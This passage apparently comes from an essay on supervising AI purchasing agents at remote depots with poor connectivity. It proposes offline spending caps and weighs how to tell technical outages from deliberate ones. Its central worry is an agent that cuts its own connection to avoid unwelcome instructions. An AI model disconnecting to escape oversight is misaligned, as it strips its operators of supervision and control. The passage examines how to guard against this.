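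Welch and colleagues dealt with this by leaving out waters with weak reception. That was fair to crews whose signals drop out for technical reasons, but it means the study can't detect crews that turn off their signals there on purpose. An operator that exempted its worst-connected sites would also miss deliberate disconnections there, and the agents at those sites would have the most freedom and the least supervision.

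It would be fairer to keep the precaution separate from any accusation. The offline limit should apply whatever caused the outage, since head office can't know the cause at the time. Reaching the limit should not count against the site or its staff. Suspending a manager or retiring an agent should require evidence beyond the lost connection, such as a router that somebody unplugged or a run of outages that began just before unwelcome instructions.

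The mountain depot still loses its 1,364 orders because of the precaution. Head office could recover some of them by allowing more low-risk purchases there, such as filters that the supplier will take back, while keeping the same cap on everything else. If the remaining losses exceed the price of a satellite connection, the company should buy the connection. It chose to run an agent in a place with a bad link, so it should pay for the supervision rather than make the depot manage with fewer parts.
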